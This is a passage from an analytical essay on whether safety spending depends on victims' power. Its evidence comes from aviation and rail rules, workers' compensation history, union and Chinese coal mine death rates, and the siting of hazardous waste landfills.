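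The House and Senate passed rival bills. Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reports a partial agreement in November 2026 that left the military provisions open. Committee leaders announced a final deal on 7 December, more than 22 months after the collision, and expected to pass it that month in a year-end package. Walsh reports that the agreed ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In by 2031. Routine and training flights would no longer qualify for the military exception, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

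The victims' families, many of whom travelled repeatedly to the Capitol, appear to have influenced Congress more than legislators' own use of the airport did. The dead included 28 members of the figure skating community, whose relatives were well organized. Congress had taken under 18 months to legislate after the Colgan crash, which happened near an airport few legislators used. The military's resistance may explain some of why it took longer than after Colgan, but an agreement on civilian aircraft alone took almost 22 months.

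### Train control and deaths on the tracks

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose engineer had been sending text messages ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Five weeks later a law required automatic train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. The system tracks each train's position and speed, compares them with the signals and speed limits ahead, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not.

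The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that train control would cost $9.55bn over 20 years, discounted at 7%, and prevent $440m of harm. It had to require the technology anyway, because Congress had named it in the law. But Congress had let the Federal Aviation Administration decide the scope of the rule on pilots' hours.

| Rule | Cost per dollar of counted benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
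| Pilot rest, passenger airlines | $0.54 to $1.04 | Required |
| Automatic train control | about $22 | Required by Congress |
| Pilot rest, cargo airlines (2014 estimate) | $45 to $150 | Voluntary |

The Chatsworth collision killed 24 passengers, nearly all the train passengers who died in the United States in 2008. That year about 290 people died at level crossings, and roughly 450 died as trespassers on the tracks. Train control does little for either group, since a train moving at a legal speed past a green signal can still hit a car or a trespasser. At the time, a federal programme spent $220m a year on improving crossings. Over 20 years, discounted in the same way, that is about $2.3bn, a quarter of the cost of train control, although crossings killed about twelve times as many people in 2008 as the Chatsworth collision did.

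The comparison is not quite fair, because railroads paid for most of train control while taxpayers paid for the crossing programme. States and railroads also spent money on crossings, and deaths there had fallen from more than 700 in 1981. The law also protected people near the tracks by covering poisonous cargoes, after chlorine from a wrecked train killed nine people at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. The clearest difference is that the 25 deaths happened in one afternoon, while the several hundred at crossings were spread over a year. Commuters in Los Angeles were not an elite, and trespassers, whom railroads had neglected in the 1890s, still had nobody to campaign for them.

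### Toxins and the cost of saving a year of life

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995) provides the strongest evidence against the elite-victim hypothesis. Tammy Tengs and colleagues gathered published estimates for 587 safety measures, from vaccines to limits on factory emissions. They divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it would save and converted the results to 1993 dollars.

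| Group of measures | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| **By agency** | |
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7.6m |
| **By hazard** | |
| Injuries at work | $68,000 |
| Toxins at work | $1.4m |
| Toxins in the environment | $4.2m |

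The typical EPA measure cost about 330 times as much per year of life saved as the typical aviation measure. The law required far more spending per year of life to protect factory workers and people living near smokestacks than to protect airline passengers, who are more influential. If officials spent most to protect people like themselves, we would expect roughly the reverse.

In the two workplace rows, measures against toxins cost about 20 times as much per year of life saved as measures against injuries. The victims in both rows are workers, so their status cannot explain the gap, but the law can. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA must set limits on toxic substances as strictly as is feasible, without balancing costs against benefits. The Clean Air Act similarly bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets national limits on air pollution, while the FAA has no such instruction.

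Some of the difference comes from the method. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5% a year, so a year saved 20 years from now counted as 38% of a year saved today, which makes preventing cancers look about 2.7 times as expensive. They counted deaths but not illnesses, and many of the costs were forecasts made before anyone had complied. The sample also included measures that no government had adopted. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that most of the environmental rules in a follow-up study by Tengs had never taken effect. None of these corrections seems large enough to close a gap of several hundredfold, but rules that were never adopted are not evidence that governments spent more on protecting the public from toxins.

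A high cost per year of life is also a poor measure of how well people are protected. A regulator could set a very strict limit on one chemical and ignore a hundred others, and its median cost would still be high. John Mendeloff argued in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) that OSHA issued few standards because each had to be so strict that employers fought it. In 1989 the agency tried to add or tighten limits for 376 substances. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance, and most of its limits still date from around 1970. Workers exposed to those substances gain nothing from the millions that the law demands elsewhere.

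Regulators can also change which deaths they put a money value on. In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped doing so for deaths from fine particles and ozone, saying its estimates were too uncertain. It still counts what the rules cost industry. The EPA has not lowered its value of a statistical life, but it no longer applies that value to deaths from these two pollutants, which account for most of the deaths in its past estimates.

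## Workers' compensation and the cost of accidents to employers

Between 1908 and 1921, American lawmakers moved much of the cost of work accidents from injured workers to their employers. Workers did the same jobs before and after, and had much the same standing. The change therefore helps separate the effect of accident costs on safety investment from the effects of workers' power and of employers sharing the danger.

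The effect of workers' compensation laws on safety is hard to isolate because nearly every state changed its law within about ten years. Aldrich notes that electric power and lower staff turnover also made factories safer between the world wars.

### The three defences

Before these laws, an employer who had neglected a duty, such as providing safe equipment or competent coworkers, could still defeat an injured worker's claim with any one of three defences. Fishback and Kantor give an example of each:

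- **Assumption of risk.** The worker knew the danger when taking the job. A steeplejack who tripped and fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
- **The fellow-servant rule.** A coworker caused the accident, as when one miner propped a roof badly and it fell on another.
- **Contributory negligence.** The worker was careless too, like a motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall.

Some legal scholars, including Posner, have argued that the defences promoted safety. For example, workers who could not collect for a colleague's mistake had a reason to report careless colleagues. This argument assumes that courts applied the rules as written, but 89% of fatal cases in Minnesota around 1909 never involved a court. Mary Conyngton, a government researcher, interviewed bereaved families in Pennsylvania and found many who thought it "useless to try to get anything" from such a powerful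 employer.

Payments to bereaved families averaged about half a year's pay but varied widely. The share of families who received nothing ranged from 22% in a Minnesota sample to 61% in Illinois. Many of these families had no good legal claim. In the surveys that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were at fault in at most 48% of accidents, so even courts that made no mistakes would have awarded most victims nothing.

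### New laws on who pays

Congress acted first for railroad workers, with a 1908 liability law that covered those in interstate commerce and sharply limited employers' defences, though workers still had to show negligence. Aldrich estimates that the cost of a worker's death to a railroad rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. At the 1889 toll of 1,972 employee deaths, the industry's annual cost would have risen from about $0.4 million to $3.9 million.

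State workers' compensation laws went further and dropped the question of fault. Workers gave up the right to sue in return for fixed benefits. New York passed a compulsory law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Most states then let employers choose whether to join the new system, but took all three defences away from those who stayed out. By Aldrich's count, 44 states passed compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, count 43.

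New Jersey's law of 1911, which many states copied, gave a widow with two children 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks. At the national average wage, that was $6.67 a week. Together the payments were worth about $1,840 at the time of death, or two and a half years' earnings. If the family had lost ten to twenty years of earnings, the employer's share of the loss rose from 3–6% to 12–25%. Washington and Oregon paid more than twice as much relative to earnings.

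Payment also became far more common. In 1915 only 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing, probably because the death had happened away from work or the worker was drunk. In Wisconsin, payments for injured workers rose from about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913. That was still less than 1% of wages, so employers had reason to prevent only the accidents that were fairly cheap to prevent.

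### Premiums and the size of the firm

Most employers buy insurance to cover these payments. American insurers start with a rate for each type of work. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) gives rates of about $40 per $100 of wages in logging and $1 in banking. A small firm pays the rate for its type of work on its payroll. For a larger firm, the insurer adjusts the premium according to the firm's claims over the previous three years, a practice called experience rating.

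Suppose the rate is $5 per $100 of payroll. A workshop with a payroll of $400,000 pays $20,000 a year whether none or three of its workers are injured. A factory with a payroll of $40m starts from a premium of $2m. If its claims are a fifth below the industry average, full experience rating would save it $400,000 a year, although real formulas usually give only part of that saving.

Insurance therefore adds almost nothing to the workshop's r. Makowsky and Bacon report that more than 80% of American firms are too small for experience rating, though they employ less than 20% of workers. Aldrich found that small companies in the early system also paid nearly the same premium whatever their safety record, and that the new laws had little effect on them.

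Higher benefits give all workers more reason to report injuries. If experience rating works, they also give firms whose premiums depend on their own claims more reason to prevent injuries. Larger firms are more closely experience-rated, so Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, expected their injury rates to rise less with benefits. Data on 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979 supported this for all injuries together, and less clearly for a second measure.

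Later evidence comes mostly from insurance claims. California's rating bureau, WCIRB, found that employers' claims fell further in the three years after their first experience rating than those of similar employers without one, according to WorkCompCentral's *WCIRB* (2023). Claims also fell faster after an employer's rating went from better than average to worse than average, according to the bureau's own notice, with the largest relative fall (8%) at medium-sized firms. But a rating worsens after a period of unusually high claims, and claims usually fall after such a period even if the employer does nothing.

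Employers can also reduce claims by discouraging workers from filing them. Campolieti found that after experience rating began, workers filed fewer claims for medical care alone and for short absences, but the costs of most types of claim did not change. Minor claims are the easiest to discourage, so the drop could reflect fewer injuries or only fewer reports.

### Deaths after the laws

Reporting is an even bigger problem for studies of the early laws. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Appendixes*, report that serious injuries recorded in Ohio rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912. Stricter reporting rules explain some of the increase, but injured workers also had something to gain by reporting now. Reported deaths rose only from 163 to 195. Because deaths are hard to hide, the main studies of the early laws count deaths.

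The economist James Chelius, whose 1976 study Fishback and Kantor review, used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He divided the number of deaths in accidents with machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened at work, by each state's labour force. After allowing for safety regulations, he found lower death rates where a state had a compensation law, and also where it had a law weakening employers' defences. The economist David Buffum got the same result with the same method in 1992, but with other control variables the effect of compensation was smaller and could have been zero.

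Buffum also found that a 1906 forerunner of the railroad liability law reduced accidents, and Aldrich reports that railroad employees' death rates fell steadily after 1910. But deaths among trespassers also fell steeply in the decade after 1910, even though the liability law gave railroads no new reason to protect them, so something else must also have been reducing deaths on the tracks.

Fishback studied coal mining in 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, the price of coal, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days that mines were open. The death rate was 28% higher under a workers' compensation law and 20% higher under a law that limited employers' defences. Buffum found increases of 19% and 25% in a separate sample. Fishback and Kantor equate a 20% rise with one more death for every 965 men working an average year. At that rate, a 28% rise would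 mean one more for about every 690.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the contrast with manufacturing to the cost of preventing accidents. A manufacturer could put a guard over a gear, and a foreman could probably see sixty workers in two hours. Coal miners worked in separate rooms, often far apart, so a foreman needed a whole day to visit sixty of them. Owners paid loaders and pick miners by the ton, so a miner lost money by stopping to prop the roof. Under the old rules, a miner who neglected the props and got hurt would probably have received little or nothing, because the employer could blame his carelessness. Compensation removed that penalty, and miners took more chances. Owners found it cheaper to pay the claims than to hire the many extra supervisors needed to prevent this.

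This explanation is weakened by the fact that these figures count deaths. A miner might risk a broken arm more readily if he would be paid for it, but a pension for his widow gives him much less reason to risk his life. Fishback and Kantor accept that compensation should encourage carelessness least where death is the likely result. Their account works better if a miner who skipped setting a roof prop could not tell whether he was risking a bruise or his life. They also cannot rule out that mines reported deaths more fully. They further claim that miners were no worse off because they had traded safety for earnings, but this is true only if miners judged the danger correctly.

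Employers in Ontario responded to compensation much as American manufacturers did. According to Silvestre's *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939*, the province had inspected factories since the 1880s, but the inspectors were few and preferred persuasion to prosecution. The death rate in manufacturing began to rise around 1900. Ontario passed a compensation law in 1914, and the death rate fell from 1918, even during the boom of 1922–1929, when output grew by 6.6% a year. Manufacturers had easily resisted the public inspectors, but by 1920 they had sixteen safety associations with their own rules and were paying for their own inspectors. Silvestre considers other causes, such as electrification and shorter hours, and finds them insufficient to explain the fall in deaths. The case still rests mainly on timing, because the study does not compare Ontario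 with a similar province that had no compensation law.

### Modern estimates

Every American state had a compensation law by 1948, so later studies compare more generous laws with less generous ones. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, but this extrapolates far beyond the benefit levels in their data.

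Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, found that more recent reforms had no detectable effect on fatal or non-fatal injuries. They studied nine kinds of state reform between 1997 and 2016, including higher payments, stricter rules of proof and limits on medical care. They compared injury rates before and after each reform with those in states that had not made it. The estimates generally rule out changes of about 10% or more.

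Earlier researchers had found that deaths fell after benefits rose but did not increase after benefits were cut. That would make sense, since a firm that has installed a machine guard is unlikely to remove it when premiums drop. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti object that these researchers did not show that injury rates in the reforming states had followed the same trend as those in other states before the reforms.

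The 1989 and 2020 findings may not conflict. If abolishing the whole system raised deaths by 20%, cutting benefits by a quarter might raise them by about 5%, too little for the later study to detect. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti also measured the combined response of employers and workers. If higher benefits made employers more careful and workers less careful by similar amounts, injury rates would stay the same.

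### Who paid for the laws

Fishback and Kantor compared hourly pay in three dangerous industries as states adopted the laws at different times, to measure how much of the new cost employers passed back to workers through lower wages. Insurance cost employers about $1.67 for every dollar of benefits a worker could expect to receive. For each dollar of expected benefits, coal miners' wages fell by $1.72 and lumber workers' by roughly 70 cents to a dollar, while pay in the unionized building trades barely moved. The same method gives a fall of $2.68 for miners in wholly non-union districts and 44 cents in wholly unionized ones. Another version of the calculation shows such a gap between union and non-union miners for the years before 1916, but not over the full period from 1911 to 1922.

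A general wage cut need not weaken an employer's reason to prevent accidents. If wages fall across a whole coalfield, a mine owner with an experience-rated premium still saves money on each accident avoided. But many non-union workers largely paid for their own insurance through lower wages. They may have gained from it anyway, because few could buy enough accident cover on their own, and families in states with better benefits needed less in savings.

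The prospect of lower wages also helps to explain why many employers backed the laws. The old system had become less predictable. The number of states limiting the defences rose from seven in 1900 to 23 in 1911, and the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding those involving trains, rose from 154 to 490. Employers had tried to get workers to give up in advance their right to sue, in return for fixed benefits, but courts refused to enforce such contracts. Fishback and Kantor point out that workers' compensation gave employers roughly that bargain by law. Insurers wanted it too, and their premiums from workers' compensation grew from nothing in 1911 to $114m in 1920.

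Unions also campaigned for the laws, though workers' influence is clearer in the details of the laws than in their passage. According to Fishback, benefits tended to be higher in states with more workers in unionized industries and lower where dangerous industries predominated. The first laws usually left out farm workers, domestic servants and the staff of very small employers. In 1940 the laws covered only about three-quarters of wages.

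### Costs that stay with the worker

In 2015, OSHA's *Adding Inequality to Injury* estimated that workers' compensation covers about 21% of the lost wages and medical costs of work injuries and illnesses. Workers and their families pay 50% out of pocket, private health insurance pays 13%, and taxpayers pay 16%. Some employers also pay higher wages for dangerous work, so r can exceed 21%. But the 21% figure overstates the incentive for a small firm whose premium doesn't depend on its own accident record.

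Many injured workers never claim workers' compensation. OSHA cites several studies in which fewer than 40% of eligible workers applied for benefits. In California, a third of workers with amputations that their employers had recorded received no benefits. Low-wage and immigrant workers often don't file claims because they fear losing their jobs or don't know their rights. The law sets benefits by the injury and the wage, but an employer is less likely to pay them when the victim is afraid to file. A worker's weak position can therefore still lower r under a no-fault system.

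Firms can also change who counts as their employee, or what the employee officially does. Reporters for the McClatchy newspapers estimated that construction firms in Texas wrongly treated 38% of their workers as independent contractors, for whom they pay no premiums. Other firms use temporary staff, whose injuries usually go on the staffing agency's insurance. A company can therefore give its most dangerous tasks to temporary workers and keep their injuries off its own insurance record. In Washington state, temporary workers in construction and manufacturing had twice the injury rate of permanent ones.

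Makowsky and Bacon looked for evidence that firms listed dangerous jobs under safer titles. They examined 35,104 federal investigations of men's deaths at work between 1990 and 2009, and in 15% of them the victim had been doing something outside his regular duties. Workers earned more for the risk of dying in such tasks only where state law made insurance expensive. In the costliest fifth of cases, the extra pay was more than $100 a year. Makowsky and Bacon infer that firms were sharing the savings from false job titles with the workers who accepted them. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from wage patterns rather than from firms caught cheating, but if job titles were honest, there would be little reason for pay to follow insurance costs in this way.

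Occupational disease is the largest gap in workers' compensation. California began to cover it in 1915, 23 states covered at least some diseases by 1939, and all did by the 1980s. Yet OSHA cites an estimate that as many as 97% of workers with occupational illnesses receive no compensation, largely because the illness appears long after the job has ended and doctors rarely connect the two. Disease kills far more American workers than injuries do, so most work-related deaths come from harm that is seldom compensated. Many asbestos victims have sued manufacturers instead.

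Texas is the only state that lets private employers leave the system. Those that left cut their injury costs by 46%, according to an estimate that Makowsky and Bacon cite. But they lose their protection from lawsuits, and if an injured worker sues, they cannot use any of the three old defences.

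## Miners' power and death rates in coal mining

Underground coal miners face much the same dangers everywhere, mainly roof falls, being crushed by coal cars, and explosions of methane and coal dust. They differ more in their power to make an owner or a government deal with those dangers, through a union, a vote or an honest inspector. If safety spending depends on the victims' power, miners with more power should have lower death rates.

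### Laws after explosions

On 6 December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys, the largest toll in any American coal mine. Public alarm led Congress to create the Bureau of Mines in 1910, according to CDC's *Improvements in Workplace Safety*, a history by the federal public health agency. Congress took 29 months, and in that time a fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed another 259 people. The new bureau could only study mines and give advice. Later federal laws also followed disasters:

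| Disaster | Dead | Federal law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Monongah, December 1907 | 362 | Bureau of Mines, May 1910 |
| Bartley, Willow Grove and Sonman, January to July 1940 | 226 | Inspectors' right to enter mines, May 1941 |
| West Frankfort, December 1951 | 119 | Limited power to close dangerous mines, July 1952 |
| Farmington, November 1968 | 78 | Mandatory standards for all coal mines, December 1969 |
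| Sago, January 2006 | 12 | Emergency plans and oxygen supplies, June 2006 |
| Upper Big Branch, April 2010 | 29 | None |

Most mining deaths happened outside disasters. In 1907, 2,534 people died in American bituminous (soft coal) mines, 869 of them in 11 incidents. The other 1,665 mostly died alone or in small groups. Falling roofs and walls have killed more American miners than any other hazard, but none of the laws in the table followed a roof fall. The 1952 law covered only hazards that could cause a major disaster, and exempted mines with fewer than 15 people underground. Congress did not set federal standards for roof support in every underground coal mine until 1969.

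Explosions and roof falls both killed miners, so the victims' status cannot explain why Congress responded to explosions and not to roof falls. Accidents that kill many people at once draw attention, as Adams had noticed on the railroads. An explosion can also wreck the mine, which gives the owner a reason to prevent it regardless of what he pays when a miner dies. One good fan protects everyone underground, while preventing roof falls depends on each miner propping the roof in a separate room.

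The mine safety laws may have mattered less than the history of disasters suggests. Explosion deaths fell from 477 a year in 1906–1910 to fewer than three a year in the early 1990s, but deaths from most other underground causes fell about as steeply. The coal industry's death rate roughly halved between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975, around the time of the 1969 act. But some of that drop came from the growth of surface mining, which is safer, and the Farmington deaths had raised the earlier average.

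The 1969 act fits the power version of the claim fairly well. The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA), the main coal union, campaigned for it, and tens of thousands of West Virginia miners had gone on strike that year over black lung disease. But the union was much weaker by the time 12 miners died at Sago, a non-union mine, and Congress still responded within six months. Television crews had broadcast the families' celebrations after a false report that the men were alive. More than twice as many miners died at Upper Big Branch, which was also non-union, but Congress passed no law in response.

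Gowrisankaran, Lutz and Burgess (2015) found that in the second year after an American mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%, depending on the measure, and productivity fell by 11%. The lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety, using standard values for deaths and injuries. Miners at these mines had gained no new power, so their employers more likely feared inspectors, lawsuits or a disaster of their own, which fits the cost version better.

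### Large employers and the first state laws

State governments regulated coal mines long before Congress did. Pennsylvania began in 1869 with its anthracite (hard coal) mines, and the main soft-coal states followed between 1872 and 1912. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2005) tested whether large employers had weakened these laws.

Fishback reasoned that if reformers had imposed mine safety laws on big companies, states with larger mines should have passed broader laws earlier and spent more on enforcement. The same pattern would appear if big companies had wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford. If big companies had resisted regulation, states with larger mines should have done the opposite. He measured breadth by counting how many of 13 provisions each state had adopted, such as daily gas checks, insulated wires and inspectors' power to close a mine. By 1930 Pennsylvania had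 ten and Texas had three.

States with larger mines tended to regulate earlier, so the dates of the laws alone don't suggest that large employers resisted them. But those states could also have had more miners and more union branches, which were both associated with earlier laws too. The link with union branches was the strongest of the three. After separating these influences, Fishback concluded that large coal employers had limited the breadth of the laws, weakened their enforcement and pressed for rules, such as a ban on riding coal cars, that inspectors would enforce more against workers than against managers.

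By contrast, states with larger factories regulated them earlier, perhaps because reformers succeeded or because big manufacturers wanted regulation to burden smaller ones. Large employers therefore did not always oppose safety laws.

Fishback's evidence on breadth is easier to interpret than the evidence on enforcement. Inspecting one mine with 500 workers costs less than inspecting ten mines with 50 each, so a state with large mines could spend less per miner and still inspect just as well. Average mine size is also only a rough measure of an owner's political influence. Still, the results support the power version from the employers' side, because a law passed to protect miners protected them less where the regulated companies were large.

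### Union and non-union mines

The most direct evidence on miners' power comes from comparing union and non-union mines in the United States. The United Mine Workers' contract let a mine's safety committee shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases. Committee members also did their own inspections and accompanied federal inspectors.

Earlier studies, mostly of the 1970s, found that union mines reported as many injuries as non-union mines or more. The legal scholar Alison Morantz suspected that this reflected differences in how miners reported injuries as well as in how often they were hurt. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), she combined federal records on 2,645 underground soft-coal mines from 1993 to 2010. The share of these mines with a union fell from 18.4% to 8.9% over the period.

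Morantz sorted injuries by how easy they are to hide. An amputation or broken bone is almost as hard to hide as a death. A strained back is easier to leave out, and a doctor may not be able to tell whether work caused it. If non-union mines report fewer of their injuries, union mines should compare worst with them on minor injuries and best on deaths. The estimates compare rates per hour worked and adjust for each mine's size, age, productivity, district, mining method and past safety record.

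| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Less visible injuries, such as strains | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

The ranges around the last two estimates are 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for deaths. Non-union mines had 278 deaths in the period. If the central estimate for deaths is right and the union caused the difference, about 180 of those people would have lived had their mines been as safe as union mines.

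The rise in minor injuries is probably mostly due to differences in reporting. Non-union miners may not report injuries for fear of losing their jobs, and Morantz cites research in which union workers were more likely to receive workers' compensation than non-union workers who described similar injury rates. Some union miners may also exaggerate their injuries, but that would not explain why they die less often.

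Differences between the mines could explain part of the result. On average, union mines were more than three times as large and ten years older. They were also far more likely to use longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face under movable roof supports. Morantz adjusted for these differences but had no data on each mine's workforce, and union miners were older and probably more experienced.

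Most researchers have argued that workers in dangerous mines have more reason to organize, which would make the estimates of unions' effect on safety too low. Morantz suggests that safer mines may instead be more likely to have a union, because the owners who spend the least on safety may be the best at defeating unions, but knows of no study that confirms this.

Another kind of selection could explain why the injury gap between union and non-union mines grew. Union mines had 8% fewer traumatic injuries in 1993–1998, a difference that could be due to chance, but about 30% fewer after that. Morantz thinks the union's training of safety committees, which it expanded in the 1980s, took years to reduce injuries. But the number of union mines in the data fell from 294 in the first six years to 65 in the last six, a much steeper fall than among non-union mines. If the worst-run union mines closed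 first, the remaining ones would have looked safer even if the union had changed nothing.

Following mines that gained or lost a union removes permanent differences between mines. In the 164 mines that did, traumatic injuries were about 10% lower under a union, which could easily be chance, and deaths were 62% lower. Morantz distrusts this comparison because more than half of these mines had a major upheaval around the same time, such as a new owner or a sharp cut in production. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to both results. The evidence that unions reduced deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence on other serious injuries, although it rests on far fewer events.

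The effect also varied with the size of the mine. In the largest quarter of mines, those with a union had 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 69% fewer deaths. In the smallest quarter, union mines had no fewer traumatic injuries. This pattern fits the explanation based on miners' power, since a small mine may not have enough workers to staff an active safety committee. It fits less well with the idea that federal inspections explain the difference, because the extra intensity of inspections at union mines was greatest at small mines.

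### Officials and mine owners in China

Chinese miners cannot form independent unions, so they depend more on government officials for protection. In 2007 China mined about twice as much coal as the United States, and at least 3,598 people died in its coal mines, compared with 34 in American mines. China's death rate per ton of coal was about 48 times the American rate.

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) examines the effects of changing who supervised coal mines. In March 1998 the central government handed its large state coal mines to the provinces. The provinces received the mines' taxes and took over safety supervision, which moved to a new national agency in February 2001. Provincial officials could therefore gain from a mine's output while deciding how strictly to inspect it. Jia and Nie argue that this made it easier for mines to pay officials to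 overlook dangerous methods.

Across 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005, the large state mines averaged about 2.5 deaths per million tons of coal. Provincial control raised the rate by about half that average. This comparison is weak by itself because the change happened everywhere at once. The state mines were also losing money at the time, and might have cut safety spending no matter who supervised them.

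Jia and Nie's comparison between provinces is more convincing. Each province has a vice governor in charge of safety, and about 43% of them were born in the province they governed. Under provincial control, death rates were about twice as high where the vice governor was a native. Jia and Nie attribute this to natives' local connections, which make it easier to arrange a corrupt deal and trust the other side to keep quiet. Native vice governors made no clear difference before 1998 or after 2001, when the central government supervised the mines. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2017), reports the same two patterns.

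The size of the native effect is uncertain because there are only 22 provinces, and the effect was only borderline statistically significant under a stricter calculation. Its direction still counts against one form of the claim about victims, that officials take most care of people like themselves. If that were true, miners should have been safer under a vice governor from their own province.

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 companies listed on China's stock markets, in mining, construction, chemicals and metals, from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if a top executive had once been a vice mayor of its home city or held a higher government post. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers each year, against 0.024 at the others. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, but their death rate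 was still two to three times as high after adjusting for such differences. The gap also appeared within the same company when a connected executive arrived or left.

Only 25 of the 276 companies mined coal, and the gap in death rates between connected and unconnected companies was smallest in coal. Fisman and Wang suggest that deaths are easier to hide at remote mines. Even if they are right, their study is better evidence about Chinese heavy industry than about coal.

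Connections seem to have protected companies from inspection. In years without a death, newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies, while 4.6% of comparable unconnected companies had a reported violation. The numbers are small, so this difference could be due to chance. In years with a death, about 16% of companies in each group had a reported violation, so the protection apparently ended once somebody died. Connected companies' share prices fell by about 8% relative to the others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, which suggests that the deaths surprised investors. Investors should not have been surprised if companies hired former officials because they expected deaths and wanted help with the consequences.

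Some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which tied officials' promotion to meeting a limit on deaths. The death rate then fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at unconnected ones. The workers had no more power than before, so this result shows that pressure on officials from above can partly replace workers' power. But the rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths, and later work by Fisman and Wang indicated that local governments had pushed the reported figures down.

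### Managers underground

In July 2010 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, tried to make managers share the miners' danger by ordering mine leaders to take turns going underground with every shift and to come back up with the workers. Detailed rules took effect that October, with fines for mines and managers who did not comply.

State media soon reported that some mines were promoting junior staff to "assistant manager" and sending them underground instead. Because the order applied to a job title, the people who set the safety budget could avoid the danger by giving the title to someone else.

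A fall in deaths would not have proved that managers acted out of fear for their own lives, because a manager underground can also notice gas, stop the work and see whether miners are propping the roof. The order exposed managers to the danger and also brought closer supervision, which American coal owners had found too expensive to provide.

Official figures show no clear change in how fast the death rate fell. Deaths per million tons of coal fell 56% from 2006 to 2009 (from 2.04 to 0.89) and 61% from 2010 to 2013 (from 0.75 to 0.29). The government was also closing thousands of small, dangerous mines throughout this period, which would have lowered the death rate even if managers had not gone underground.

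## Who lives near hazardous plants

People who live beside a waste dump or a chemical plant, whom Perrow classes as third-party victims, cannot press for safety by refusing to work, as miners can. If firms and officials take less care where the people at risk have little power, hazardous plants should stand mostly near poor and minority neighbourhoods, and those plants should have more accidents than similar plants elsewhere. Researchers test both predictions with maps and census data, and their results depend heavily on how they define the area around a plant.

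### Warren County and the first counts

In 1978, someone illegally dumped PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads, and the state needed a landfill for the contaminated soil. *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, a 1983 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes how the state chose the site. Officials screened more than 90 sites and narrowed them to two that they rated about equal, in Chatham and Warren counties. Chatham County owned its site and would not sell, and the state had no power to take it. The landfill went to Warren County, where 60% of residents were Black.

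Two lawsuits held up construction for three years and then failed. In 1982 residents and civil rights groups protested, and police made more than 500 arrests. A federal judge refused to stop the landfill, noting that nobody had suggested in the earlier hearings that race was a motive. Race may not have been a motive, but the outcome would still fit the power version of the claim, because Chatham could refuse the landfill by keeping its land.

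After the protests, two members of Congress asked GAO who lived near such landfills in eight southeastern states. GAO found four landfills, in areas that were 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% Black, while the states around them were 22% to 30% Black. The four areas had about 3,000 residents in total. GAO did not examine why the sites were chosen or who lived there at the time.

The first national count was the United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), which covered 415 commercial facilities that treated, stored or buried other firms' hazardous waste. In postal districts with one facility, minorities made up 24% of residents on average, compared with 12% in districts with none. Where there were two or more facilities, or one of the country's five largest landfills, the figure was 38%. Race predicted a facility's location better than income or house prices did.

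These averages exaggerate the gap. They give a thinly populated rural district as much weight as a crowded city one, so the figure for districts without a facility is only 12%, although minorities made up about 20% of Americans in 1980. A 1994 update that counted people instead of districts found that minorities made up 34% of the population near facilities and 25% elsewhere. The church also reported that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with an abandoned or uncontrolled toxic site. So did more than half of all Americans, including 54% of white people.

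### Tracts and circles

Douglas Anderton and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts challenged the church's result in a 1994 study that the company Waste Management helped fund. They used census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people that are usually much smaller than postal districts, and compared only tracts in metropolitan areas that had a facility. Black people made up 14.5% of residents in tracts with a facility and 15.2% in tracts without one. Manufacturing workers were the only group consistently more common near the facilities.

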